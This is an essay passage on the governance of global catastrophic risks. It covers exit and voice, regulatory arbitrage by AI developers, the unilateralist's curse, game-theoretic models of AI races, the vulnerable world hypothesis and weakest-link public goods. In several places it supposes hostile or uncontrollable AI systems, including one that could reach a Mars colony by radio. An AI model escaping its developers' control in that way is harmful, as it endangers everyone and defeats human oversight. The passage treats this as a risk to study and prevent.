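Hirschman recognised that people can't fully leave some things. Parents can take a child out of a state school, but the family will still live among people educated in state schools. The parents therefore have a reason to stay and push for improvement, because they will suffer the results either way.

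In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Leonard Schoppa looks back at Hirschman's book after fifty years and disputes some recent theorists' idea that people have power only when they can leave easily. He argues that limits on exit help bring about collective action. This suggests a more hopeful view of global dangers. If nobody can escape a danger, the rich and well connected have to share it, and they are often the people best able to make a government listen.

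Nobody could move away from the fallout of nuclear tests in the 1950s and early 1960s, when radioactive strontium from tests in the atmosphere turned up in milk and in children's teeth across the world. Protest movements grew, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, partly because of the protests and partly because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers. France and China didn't sign and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. Their fallout also reached people in other countries, but protest works best on a government that depends on the people protesting.

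David Hume argued in 1748 that a poor labourer with no foreign language and no savings does not consent to a government merely by failing to emigrate. He compared the labourer to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Remaining on board does not mean the man consents to the captain's authority. Cheaper travel and open borders would answer much of this objection in ordinary politics, but not for a global danger. Nobody can escape such a danger by moving, so staying put is no evidence that anyone accepts it.

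Somin, a leading advocate of exit, uses a similar argument against world government, which he calls "a regime with no exit". If it turned oppressive, people would have nowhere to flee. He thinks there are better ways to prevent a nuclear war or an environmental catastrophe, but he accepts that if world government were the only way, its benefits might outweigh even the risk of inescapable oppression.

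### The developer can still move

When a project endangers every country, people cannot escape the danger by moving, but the company running it can still avoid safety rules it finds too strict by taking the project to another country.

Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that competition over AI makes governments and companies weigh two risks. One is regulatory arbitrage, in which firms move their activities to wherever the rules suit them best. The other is fragmentation, in which rules differ so much that firms have to build separate products for separate countries. In a shorter account, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the model as a game between a government and the firms it regulates. The government decides whether to regulate. If it does, each firm complies or evades the rules. The government then tightens enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and a firm that finds the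 rules too costly can withdraw from the country.

According to Lancieri and colleagues, when a firm withdraws from a country, the country may lose access to new technology but its citizens are protected. That is true of the harms regulators usually have in mind, such as a chatbot's misuse of personal data. If a firm stops offering the chatbot in France, it stops collecting data there. But withdrawal does not protect people from a system that its developers may be unable to control, because the firm can build the system somewhere else and French residents will face the same danger as before.

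When several countries play this game, the result may be a patchwork of local rules, a common standard, one powerful jurisdiction's rules applied everywhere, or full fragmentation. Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation with selective cooperation. They suggest that President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several of the previous administration's AI safety measures, may have been an invitation to shift operations to the United States.

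In their examples, firms respond to rules mostly by changing where they sell. Google and Meta left China rather than accept its censorship laws, and Meta and Apple delayed AI products in Europe. These cases don't show how readily a firm would move the development of a dangerous system, which requires data centres, electricity and engineers. Moving may be getting easier. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* predicts that companies will depend less on specialised workers as AI does more of the work, and will give more weight to computing capacity, cheap electricity and favourable regulation when choosing a location. A strict jurisdiction with a large market also has some influence over firms abroad, because they want to sell there.

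The possibility of moving can change a government's decision even if no firm ever moves. A country with a sixth of the people at risk would refuse the earlier project, because it would gain 10 and suffer about 17. But if the developer will certainly find another host, the country suffers 17 whatever it decides, and by refusing it would only lose the 10. If the chance that somebody else will take the project is 40 per cent, the country is indifferent, and if the chance is any higher, it accepts.

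People in permissive jurisdictions may also have little power to object. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Silicon Valley Effect* (2025), Chinmayi Arun argues that profit drives the large AI companies to "exploit and experiment on vulnerable populations" where regulation allows it. Those people may be poor, and other countries may refuse to admit them.

Somin sees a similar imbalance with property. When workers and money can leave, a local government may be tempted to exploit the owners of land and buildings, which can't be moved. Because foot voting won't protect this property, he wants constitutions to do it. Nobody can move away from a global danger, so by the same reasoning everyone needs some protection other than the right to leave.

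### When permissive rules harm only the willing

People can sometimes leave for laxer rules without threatening anyone else. Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, has written many of its own regulations, although its legal status in Honduras is disputed. An American company called Minicircle has offered visitors there an experimental gene therapy, an injection of DNA meant to make the body produce more follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. The treatment may be useless or harmful, but the DNA isn't contagious, and nearly all of the risk falls on adults who travelled to the island to take it.

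The home share of that risk is close to zero because most customers leave Próspera afterwards. The reasoning about sewage and smokestacks implies that Próspera is far too lax, and perhaps it is. But anyone who doesn't want the risk can decline the injection, whereas people downstream of a sewage pipe have no such choice. The main spillover is the cost of treating any complications in customers' own countries. Other countries may also learn something if the company publishes honest results. This would change if the therapy used a virus that could spread from person to person, because one customer's consent would then expose everyone else.

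### Utopias with an open door

Two political theories rely almost completely on the right to leave, and both address communities that harm outsiders. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined worlds designed by the people in them, where anyone could leave to live in a new world of their own design. One world could affect another only by attracting its members. The nearest real equivalent, which he called a framework for utopia, is a society of many communities with different ways of life. A community could ban books or share all property, as long as nobody had to join.

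Nozick knew that real communities interfere with each other. He gave a central authority the job of preventing invasions, settling disputes between communities and enforcing the right to leave. He said little there about how it would judge a community that endangered all the others, but he had discussed risk at length earlier in the book. A society can forbid a risky act, allow it if the actor compensates anyone who is hurt, or allow it if the actor compensates everyone exposed to the risk. For pollution, he thought the sensible test was whether those who benefit could pay for all the damage and still be better off.

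That test would stop the projects that a selfish host would permit. A project with a benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 100 could pay its victims only a tenth of what it owed them. But the money would be hard to collect, because after a catastrophe the developer would be bankrupt and many of the victims dead. Nozick saw that nobody can compensate the dead and suggested paying people for bearing the risk instead, but he also recognised that calculating and making these payments could be enormously expensive. A project that risked a pandemic would have to pay everyone on Earth.

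He couldn't find a principled way to say how small a chance of harm can be and still violate someone's rights. Many acts that each carry too little risk to cause alarm can together pose a serious danger. Somebody then has to decide which to allow, and he admitted that people without a central authority have no obvious way to do that. So even this defence of a minimal state allows for a common decision about shared hazards.

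The blogger Scott Alexander proposed a similar scheme in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals a chain of uninhabited islands, and like-minded groups sail there to found colonies under whatever rules they like. A thin central government, UniGov, stops them from fighting and flies out anyone who wants to leave. It also deals with spillovers. For example, if some colonies emit so much carbon that global warming threatens the others, UniGov orders them to stop and sends in the army if they refuse.

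Alexander doubted that the scheme could work in practice. There are no empty islands left, and few Americans move even to a neighbouring state for its laws. *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star*, a critique of Alexander's post, goes further and argues that nothing about politics follows from a world so unlike ours. That seems too strong, because the rule about carbon doesn't depend on empty islands. It shows that even a world designed around exit needs some rules that nobody can escape by moving.

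The rule would be harder to apply to laboratories or AI systems. UniGov can see a colony burning coal and has years to act. But if it waits for a virus to escape, the army will arrive too late, so it would have to inspect laboratories in advance and decide how much risk is acceptable. That is a much larger job than Alexander had in mind when he wrote that UniGov does "very very little".

It would also bring back the problem Alexander was trying to escape. He complained that people can justify almost any ban by alleging some indirect harm, and that arguments about such harms never end. He proposed letting each side live by its own view. That can work for two colonies that disagree about whether pornography damages society, but not if they disagree about whether a laboratory has one chance in 10,000 or one in 200,000 of causing a pandemic, because both will live with whatever the laboratory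 does.

### Would distance in space help?

Settling other planets might restore the separation that competition between jurisdictions needs. It would probably work against a virus, because a trip to Mars takes months, long enough for most infections to become apparent, and a colony that needed nothing from Earth could turn ships back. But only a few people could go, and the colony would protect humanity's survival, not the billions who stayed behind. Distance would offer less protection against a hostile AI system, which could reach Mars by radio in minutes if the colony's computers accepted its messages.

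The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expanding into space would make catastrophe more likely. Colonies could become rivals, and anyone able to deflect asteroids might also be able to aim one at the Earth.

Even moving to another star might not take people out of danger. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, lists dangers that might destroy a civilisation spread across the galaxy, including self-replicating machines and vacuum decay, the hypothetical collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of experts, explains that the collapse would spread at nearly the speed of light and change the effective laws of physics as it went.

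Stone argues that more jurisdictions would mean more experiments, each of which would put all of them at risk. If 100,000 independent settlements each had a one-in-a-million chance per century of starting such a disaster, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 10 per cent in the first century and 99 per cent after 5,000 years.

The argument is weakest on whether any such disaster is physically possible. One reader replied under Stone's post that a civilisation which had surrounded even one star with solar collectors would be almost impossible to destroy unless we are badly wrong about physics. On that view, the post's title should have referred to unlikely risks rather than probable doom. The objection is fair, since multiplying a risk of zero by 100,000 still gives zero. In the sequel, *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, Stone considers defences such as equipment to detect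 and repel strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself, but concedes that there may be no defence against vacuum decay except fleeing at close to the speed of light. The expansion of the universe would eventually carry some settlements out of reach, but readers in another exchange under the original post estimated that this would take about 20 billion years.

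## Will a jurisdiction hold back if it would share the disaster?

A pandemic or a hostile AI system would be a shared hazard, a danger that strikes every jurisdiction, including the one that caused it. A government that lets sewage flow into the next country suffers little from it, but no government wants to destroy itself. If the disaster would be bad enough, perhaps fear will restrain every government and make a common rule unnecessary.

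The argument works even for small countries. If a catastrophe killed everyone, a country with a home share of 1 per cent would still lose everything. Suppose a project would make the country 1 per cent better off if it succeeded and wipe it out if it failed. A government that cared nothing for foreigners should still refuse if it thought the chance of failure was above about 1 per cent. It would accept smaller risks, and twenty countries that each accepted a risk of 0.5 per cent would together run a risk of nearly 10 per cent. But fear of catastrophe would at least deter governments from the most reckless projects.

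People who would share a disaster sometimes check for it without being told to. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, realised that the heat of the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory at Los Alamos, told his superior and ordered more calculations, which indicated that it wouldn't happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) contrasts this success with a miscalculation before an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons, or 8 at most, because they assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the explosion. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

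Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that the scientists miscalculated the power of the later bomb and not whether the earlier one would ignite the atmosphere. Wanting to survive gave them a reason to calculate carefully both times, but it didn't ensure that they got the right answer.

### When the most optimistic government decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the example of twenty countries that can each cool the Earth by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Every government wants what is best for the world. Nineteen conclude that spraying would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead, and the whole planet cools. The paper uses the term "unilateralist's curse" for this problem. When any one of several people or governments can act alone, whoever has the most favourable opinion of the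 project decides for everyone. The more of them there are, the more likely that opinion is to be badly wrong.

In their model, each of *n* governments estimates the project's value to the world and goes ahead if its estimate is positive. The project is in fact harmful, and *p* is the chance that any one government wrongly approves it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all of them refuse is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one approves is

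*P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the project is harmful by one standard deviation, the typical size of an error. A single government would approve it 16 per cent of the time. With four governments, the chance that at least one approves is about 50 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent.

Suppose a project would kill everyone, and each of the world's 195 countries has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly permitting it. The chance that at least one does so is about 86 per cent. If each country's chance of error were only 0.1 per cent, it would still be about 18 per cent.

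None of these governments is selfish, so their mistake doesn't come from bearing only a small share of the disaster. As Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point out in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, real governments can be both selfish and mistaken. A self-interested government may approve a project that is good for itself and bad for the world, or it may overestimate what it will gain.

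The figure of 86 per cent assumes 195 independent judgements, which is unrealistic for most dangers. If only ten countries had the technology, the chance that at least one would make the mistake would be just under 10 per cent. Governments also read the same scientific papers and consult many of the same experts, so their judgements are not fully independent. Suppose the published evidence is sound 98 per cent of the time, in which case every government refuses, and misleading the rest of the time, when each has an even chance of approving. Each government still has a 1 per cent chance of making the mistake, but the chance that at least one of the 195 does so falls to about 2 per cent.

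But when shared evidence misleads, about half the world's governments approve the project, and consulting them would reveal no problem. The scientists who ignored the second kind of lithium all made the same mistake. Agreement is reassuring only if governments have also done some of the work separately.

The curse also disappears if no government could ever be wrong by enough to mistake a fatal project for a good one, because adding more governments would then make no difference. Errors might be limited in this way for a plan to detonate every nuclear weapon at once. This is less likely for an experiment on a virus, where experts dispute the probability of an accident.

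### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and his co-authors propose that anyone able to act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. Governments could begin by sharing their data and reasoning. This would help with most projects, but with some the information itself is dangerous. A country that had discovered how to make HIV spread through the air could not safely publish the method to get second opinions. Governments may also still disagree after seeing all the evidence.

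A government that favors a project could instead consider that its decision matters only if every other government refuses, in which case it should suspect that it has missed something. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious it should therefore be, in a model where a project is equally likely beforehand to be good or bad. If only one government can act, it should go ahead on any positive estimate of the project's value. If two can act, each should require an estimate at least 0.54 standard errors above zero, and if four can act, at least 1 standard error.

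*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this reasoning further. Suppose fifteen people are deciding separately whether to publish a paper that is equally likely to be good or bad for the world, and each person's impression is right 75 per cent of the time. If everyone followed their impressions, a bad paper would appear 99 per cent of the time. People who reason carefully would publish only about 15 per cent of the time when their impression was favourable, because the others' decision not to publish would suggest that the paper was bad. A bad paper would then appear about 43 per cent of the time, which is still a poor result, and the group would also fail to publish a good paper about 18 per cent of the time. A majority vote would reduce the chance of approving a bad paper to about 2 per cent.

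Governments may find this kind of modesty harder than the fifteen people in the example do. The calculation assumes that everyone judges the paper equally well, but a government that sees 194 others refuse can tell itself that they are timid, badly informed or protecting their own industries.

People can also keep their own opinions while following a rule about who decides, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would lift the curse, because the choice would rest on one ordinary judgement instead of the most optimistic one. A more practical rule is to obey existing laws. But for technologies that cross borders, obeying national law only moves the problem from individuals to governments, since the most optimistic government will be the most likely to allow the work.

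A majority vote among countries would solve this if they all accepted the result, but they would first have to agree on who votes. If only the countries able to carry out the project voted, a country that had given up the technology as too dangerous would have no say, and the result would lean towards approval. A country might also vote while intending to go ahead whatever the result. Requiring every country to agree would reverse the curse, because the most pessimistic government would decide for everyone and the world would lose good projects.

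Scientists have agreed to hold back on a small scale. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for the work. The scientists belonged to one profession, and most probably expected to be allowed to resume.

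The main objection to all this is that people who ignored the majority have done a great deal of good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, builds its case on the original paper's admission that history may not support its principle. The original paper accepts that many scientific and political advances began with people whose contemporaries would have stopped them, but replies that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse may have been useful when most people were too obedient. A better reply for shared hazards is that the historical record contains only mistakes that humanity survived. In 1859 an Australian landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits for hunting. Their descendants ruined large areas of farmland, but Australians survived and could learn from the mistake.

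### When waiting lets a rival go first

A government may judge the danger correctly and still go ahead, because it expects that a rival will if it doesn't. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman began the formal study of this problem with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, the advantage of being first leads teams developing AI to neglect safety.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a larger disaster would not make the racers any more careful. Two states are close to building an AI system that would give its owner dominance over the other. The system is safe with probability *π* and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each state *D*. If it is safe, it is worth *V*, of which the state that deploys it second receives a share *S*. Deploying first costs *I*. The leader and the follower can expect

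*L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I*,

*F = SπV − (1 − π)D*.

A state prefers to lead if *L* is greater than *F*. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels.

Suppose the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the winner takes everything, *V* is 100, *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000. The leader can expect to lose 130 and the follower 200, so each state would rather lead, although both would be better off if neither deployed. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the leader would expect to lose 1,930 and the follower 2,000, so leading would still be better by 70. States deploy at an expected loss across a range of values that Tan calls the "suicide region", which grows as the disaster gets worse.

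The result assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy the same risky system. Waiting then avoids none of the danger, just as a country avoids none by turning away a developer who will go elsewhere. If the rival would instead deploy with probability *r*, the expected loss from waiting in the first example is 200*r*, and going ahead is better only if *r* is above 65 per cent. When the disaster is ten times as bad, *r* has to be above 96.5 per cent. A larger disaster therefore gives a state more reason to wait, unless it is certain that its rival will deploy.

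Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They reached the opposite conclusion about AI, finding that two states can keep to an agreement to be careful if the harm from a disaster is greater than the advantage of moving first. The states in their model choose before the race has started, whereas Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the rival's decision is still open, an empirical question that can't be resolved with either model.

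Differences in judgement can make the race worse. If a state believes its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, it will think that going first protects the world. This 10-point difference adds 100 to the value of leading in the first example, and 1,000 with the larger disaster. The more such a state fears disaster, the more it wants to hurry. Both states can believe that their own system is safer, although at most one of them can be right.

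Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, since governments would learn only that *D* is large. That seems too pessimistic, because a frightening accident might also convince each government that the other was likely to stop, which would lower *r*.

### When rivals can slow down together

Tan's states make one decision at the end of the race, but the two firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and each can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh wanted to know when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. They wrote after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Several of his competitors soon supported the idea.

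In the model, safety knowledge improves at a constant rate, more slowly than the firms can improve their technology. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what current safety knowledge can handle. If it goes beyond that, a disaster may end both firms' profits, and the risk grows as the firm gets further ahead of safety knowledge. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does.

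Suppose that for each step forward, a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 from its own progress and shrinks at a rate of 1 from its rival's. Safety improves at half the firms' top speed. Profits then grow at a rate of 1 if both firms race and 0.5 if both keep pace with safety. If the rate of disaster in a race, suitably averaged, is below the difference of 0.5, the extra growth is worth the danger to both firms and they can't keep up a joint slowdown.

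A firm that slows to the speed of safety while its rival races gives up growth at a rate of 1, half of the 2 its own progress would add at top speed. If the rate of disaster is above 1, the firm gains by slowing down for at least a while, even if its rival never does. Permanent racing is then no longer an equilibrium, meaning a pattern that neither firm would gain by abandoning alone. If the rate of disaster is between 0.5 and 1, racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria, so two firms in the same position might do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

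A greater danger can therefore restrain these firms, because slowing down reduces the risk and the rival can respond. But it may not restrain them if safety is already far behind. In this model, the leader then keeps racing forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while the systems it had already built remained dangerous.

Secrecy also makes cooperation harder, because a firm that can hide its progress can build up a lead before its rival notices and starts racing. In the middle range of danger, the firms can keep pace with safety only if such a lead would be noticed soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators report on their unreleased systems.

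They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A government has more at stake than a firm's future profits, and they note that counting wider losses would make restraint easier. But governments hide military projects for longer than firms hide products, and a state may fear conquest, which is worse than a fall in profits. The model also has no point at which the winner gains permanent control. If such a point exists and both states are close to it, Tan's model is probably the better guide.

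### How much of the race comes from sharing the danger?

Firms that share a danger may race because each wants the prize, or because each ignores the harm its speed does to the others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate these two causes. In the paper, three AI laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making more capable systems. A catastrophe at any of them would destroy what all three stand to gain. Each therefore counts only a third of their combined losses, much like a host country with a home share of a third.

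In Gan's main example, three laboratories get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint gains would lengthen this period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent. If arriving early no longer improved a laboratory's chance of winning the prize, the risk of catastrophe would fall to 12 per cent. If the laboratories instead still competed for the prize, but each counted all the harm its research did to all three, the risk would fall to 33 per cent.

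How much of the extra risk is attributed to the shared hazard depends on which cause is removed first. Making the laboratories count the full harm closes about 61 per cent of the gap between a 75 and a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe if it is done first, but only about 9 per cent if the prize contest has already been removed. The average of the two orders is about 35 per cent, and it rises to 56 per cent when the race carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75. The two causes strengthen each other, because a laboratory that counts only a third of the harm needs only a third as much reason to hurry.

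These numbers illustrate how the causes interact and are not forecasts. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. The laboratories count only their own commercial stakes. A government that counted its citizens' lives would have more reason to slow down, though it might also value winning more.

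Gan finds that if one laboratory slows to the speed a common rule would set, its rivals slow only part of the way. Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also has a limited effect. If every laboratory had to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent, and the laboratories would raise their spending on research from 50 to 75 per cent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to reduce the danger somewhat without slowing the race.

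### Is there really a prize?

All three models assume that being ahead is valuable. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) disputes this for governments that remove safety rules to win the AI race, a policy Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". In 2025, for example, the U.S. House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that the country would lose to China without it. The measure did not become law.

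Abiri argues that the policy depends on three false beliefs. The first is that a lead will last, though the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. The second is that rules slow innovation, though clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is that deregulation makes a country more secure, though it also makes cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI systems more likely. If every country deregulates out of fear of the others, they all become less safe.

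In Tan's model, states have less reason to rush if leads are short-lived. If the second state to arrive could expect 40 per cent of the benefits, the system would have to be five times as valuable before anyone rushed to deploy it. If both states could expect equal shares, neither would have any reason to go first. But a gap of 2 per cent on public tests doesn't prove that the benefits would be split so evenly. If AI systems become able to improve themselves quickly, a lead of a few months at the right moment could be decisive.

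Abiri's argument is also more hopeful than its title suggests. If removing safety rules harms even the country that removes them, a government would be better off keeping its rules whatever its rivals did. It would need to understand its own interests better, but it wouldn't need a treaty. On this argument, self-restraint fails because politicians believe their country would gain by removing the rules, and companies that dislike regulation have good reason to encourage that belief.

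### Those who would accept the risk

Suppose the calculations in 1942 had shown a 1 per cent chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and that ruling it out would have taken ten more years. Bostrom thinks the Manhattan Project's leaders would have wanted all of humanity to wait. But they would have feared that Hitler would not wait, so they might have tested the bomb anyway. A ruler who expects to be overthrown and killed might also take such a risk, because he has little left to lose, and some people would welcome the destruction.

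Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

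The argument's first assumption is that the urn contains a black ball. Nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Nobody chose the laws of physics that make nuclear weapons hard to build, so the world may have survived so far more through luck than through good policy. This example shows that a black ball is conceivable, but not that one exists. Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable.

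It also requires that people keep inventing. Bostrom considers a complete halt unrealistic and thinks it would itself be a catastrophe. But governments could restrict particular dangerous technologies without stopping other invention. He suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. This helps only if people recognise the danger before they invent the technology.

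The semi-anarchic condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. States also have no reliable way to solve problems that require them to cooperate, especially when their security is at stake. And people's motives vary widely, with a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

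The risk of a disaster depends heavily on how many people are able to cause one. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a weapon that could devastate the world. If 1,000 people could make one, the chance that at least one of them would use it is about 1 per cent. If a million people could, it is more than 99.99 per cent. Bostrom points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist group Al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. Both failed, which suggests that people with the motive to use such weapons don't often have the skill to make them, but this is reassuring only while the weapons remain difficult to make.

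For dangers like these, a government's fear of disaster is not enough. It must also be able to stop any residents who do not share its fear. Bostrom thinks a complete defence against easily made weapons would need constant surveillance of everyone in the world. Many people would consider such surveillance a disaster too, and Hanson warns against relying too heavily on governance.

Vulnerability can also come from ordinary motives. A technology might let whichever state attacks first safely destroy its enemy, so that each attacks out of fear of the other. Or millions of people might each do a little damage that adds up to devastation, as would happen if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide. In the second case, no single country could prevent the disaster by holding back.

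Some accidents would happen even if every government cooperated. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into strange matter. If all governments had examined the plans and sincerely judged them safe, a common rule would also have permitted it.

The hypothesis is difficult to test because it sets no date and does not specify exactly how much policing or cooperation would be enough. If civilisation survives another thousand years, a believer can say that the black ball is still in the urn. The hypothesis is more useful for checking whether a particular technology could be a black ball.

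### When fear is enough

Self-restraint works best when only a few governments could cause the disaster and they rarely misjudge the risk. If ten governments made independent errors, each would have to keep its chance of mistakenly approving a project to about 0.1 per cent for the combined chance to stay at 1 per cent. Each must also expect to lose more from a disaster than it could gain from the project, and be able to control its own residents. If rivals are racing, they must be able to see one another slow down before any of them can secretly build a decisive lead.

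Nuclear weapons in the later part of the Cold War came fairly close to this. Few states could make them, and governments guarded them carefully. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had enough weapons that could survive an attack, many of them on submarines, to make a first strike suicidal. A state that didn't strike first could therefore expect to survive. Even so, Bostrom notes that some scholars think the world needed a good deal of luck to avoid a nuclear war.

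Research on dangerous viruses requires no rare material like plutonium, and many countries have suitable laboratories. Experts disagree about the risks, so the main worry is that some country will misjudge them. Tan includes this research among the races that the suicide region could describe, but the first country to make a virus more contagious would not come close to dominating the others, so countries should feel less pressure to hurry. Fewer states and firms can build the most capable AI systems, which limits the number of independent mistakes. But they have much more reason to race, and they can't easily find out what the others have built but not yet released.

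## Is the world only as safe as its least careful jurisdiction?

If fear of disaster restrains most governments but not all, the least careful one would seem to determine how safe everyone is. Economists have a precise version of this weakest-link idea, and it fits some cross-border dangers much better than others.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, which has no government and where each resident builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. When the sea rises, it pours over the lowest dike and floods the whole island, so any work spent building higher than that dike is wasted.

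Flood protection from Anarchia's dikes is a weakest-link good, which means the common benefit depends only on the smallest contribution. With a summation good, the benefit depends on the total of all contributions, as when countries cut their emissions of a gas that mixes throughout the atmosphere. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when several countries try to deflect an asteroid and one success saves everybody. If three jurisdictions contribute 2, 5 and 9, the common benefit is 2 for a weakest-link good, 16 for a summation good and 9 for a best-shot good.

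These differences affect how much people contribute voluntarily. Hirshleifer found that people supply too little of a summation good, and that the shortfall is usually much smaller for a weakest-link good and larger for a best-shot good. A resident of Anarchia who neglects a dike and relies on the neighbours will be flooded along with them, but a country that leaves the asteroid to somebody else may still be saved. Hirshleifer thought the weakest-link case explained why people are so unselfish in disasters, when survival may depend on everyone doing their part.

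The economist Hal Varian applied the same three structures to computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. He argues that in the weakest-link case, the party that gains least from care, relative to its cost, determines how reliable the system is for everyone. A larger group is more likely to include a party with little to gain from care, so reliability falls as the group grows. That would be discouraging for a world of 195 countries if its dangers really had this structure.

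Scott Barrett, another economist, sorted the problems of international cooperation in a similar way in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). According to Anomaly's (2009) review of the book, Barrett placed them on a spectrum. Diverting an asteroid needs a single best effort by one country, slowing climate change needs the combined efforts of many, and eradicating polio needs every country to take part. Barrett also discussed mutual restraint, where the benefit comes from countries not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons.

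Most of the dangers from engineered viruses and advanced AI call for restraint, but how much one country's restraint helps can depend on what the others do. Each country that stopped testing nuclear bombs in the atmosphere removed its own share of the fallout, whatever the others did, so restraint worked like a summation good. But if twenty governments know how to make a deadly virus and nineteen keep the method secret, their silence no longer protects anyone once the twentieth publishes it.

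Even Anarchia may be a bad example. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, a University of Tasmania working paper from 2000, points out that a resident can build a dike all the way round their own land. Suppose the island is a square, with one resident in the western half and one in the eastern half. Each has two sides' worth of coast, counting the half-sides at the top and bottom. If the eastern resident refuses to build, the western one can stay dry by building along their own coast and adding a third side's length across the middle of the island. If the eastern resident later changes his mind, he can use the middle dike and build only along his own coast. Together they will have built five sides' worth of dike when four would have been enough. Cooperating would have saved them the cost of the fifth, but each could protect their own land without the other's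 help.

Real jurisdictions can sometimes build an inner dike too. New Zealand did so in 2020 by closing its border, at great cost, and a government can protect its computers more cheaply by securing its own servers. But no jurisdiction has such a defense against a change in the sunlight reaching the whole planet.

### Accidents add up

Consider a danger against which no inner dike would help, so that a disaster anywhere reaches everyone. Let *pᵢ* be the chance that jurisdiction *i* causes the disaster in a given year. The calculation is the one for the unilateralist's curse, except that each jurisdiction has its own risk. If accidents in different places are independent, the chance of disaster is

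*P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)*.

When the individual risks are small, *P* is very close to their sum, *p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ*.

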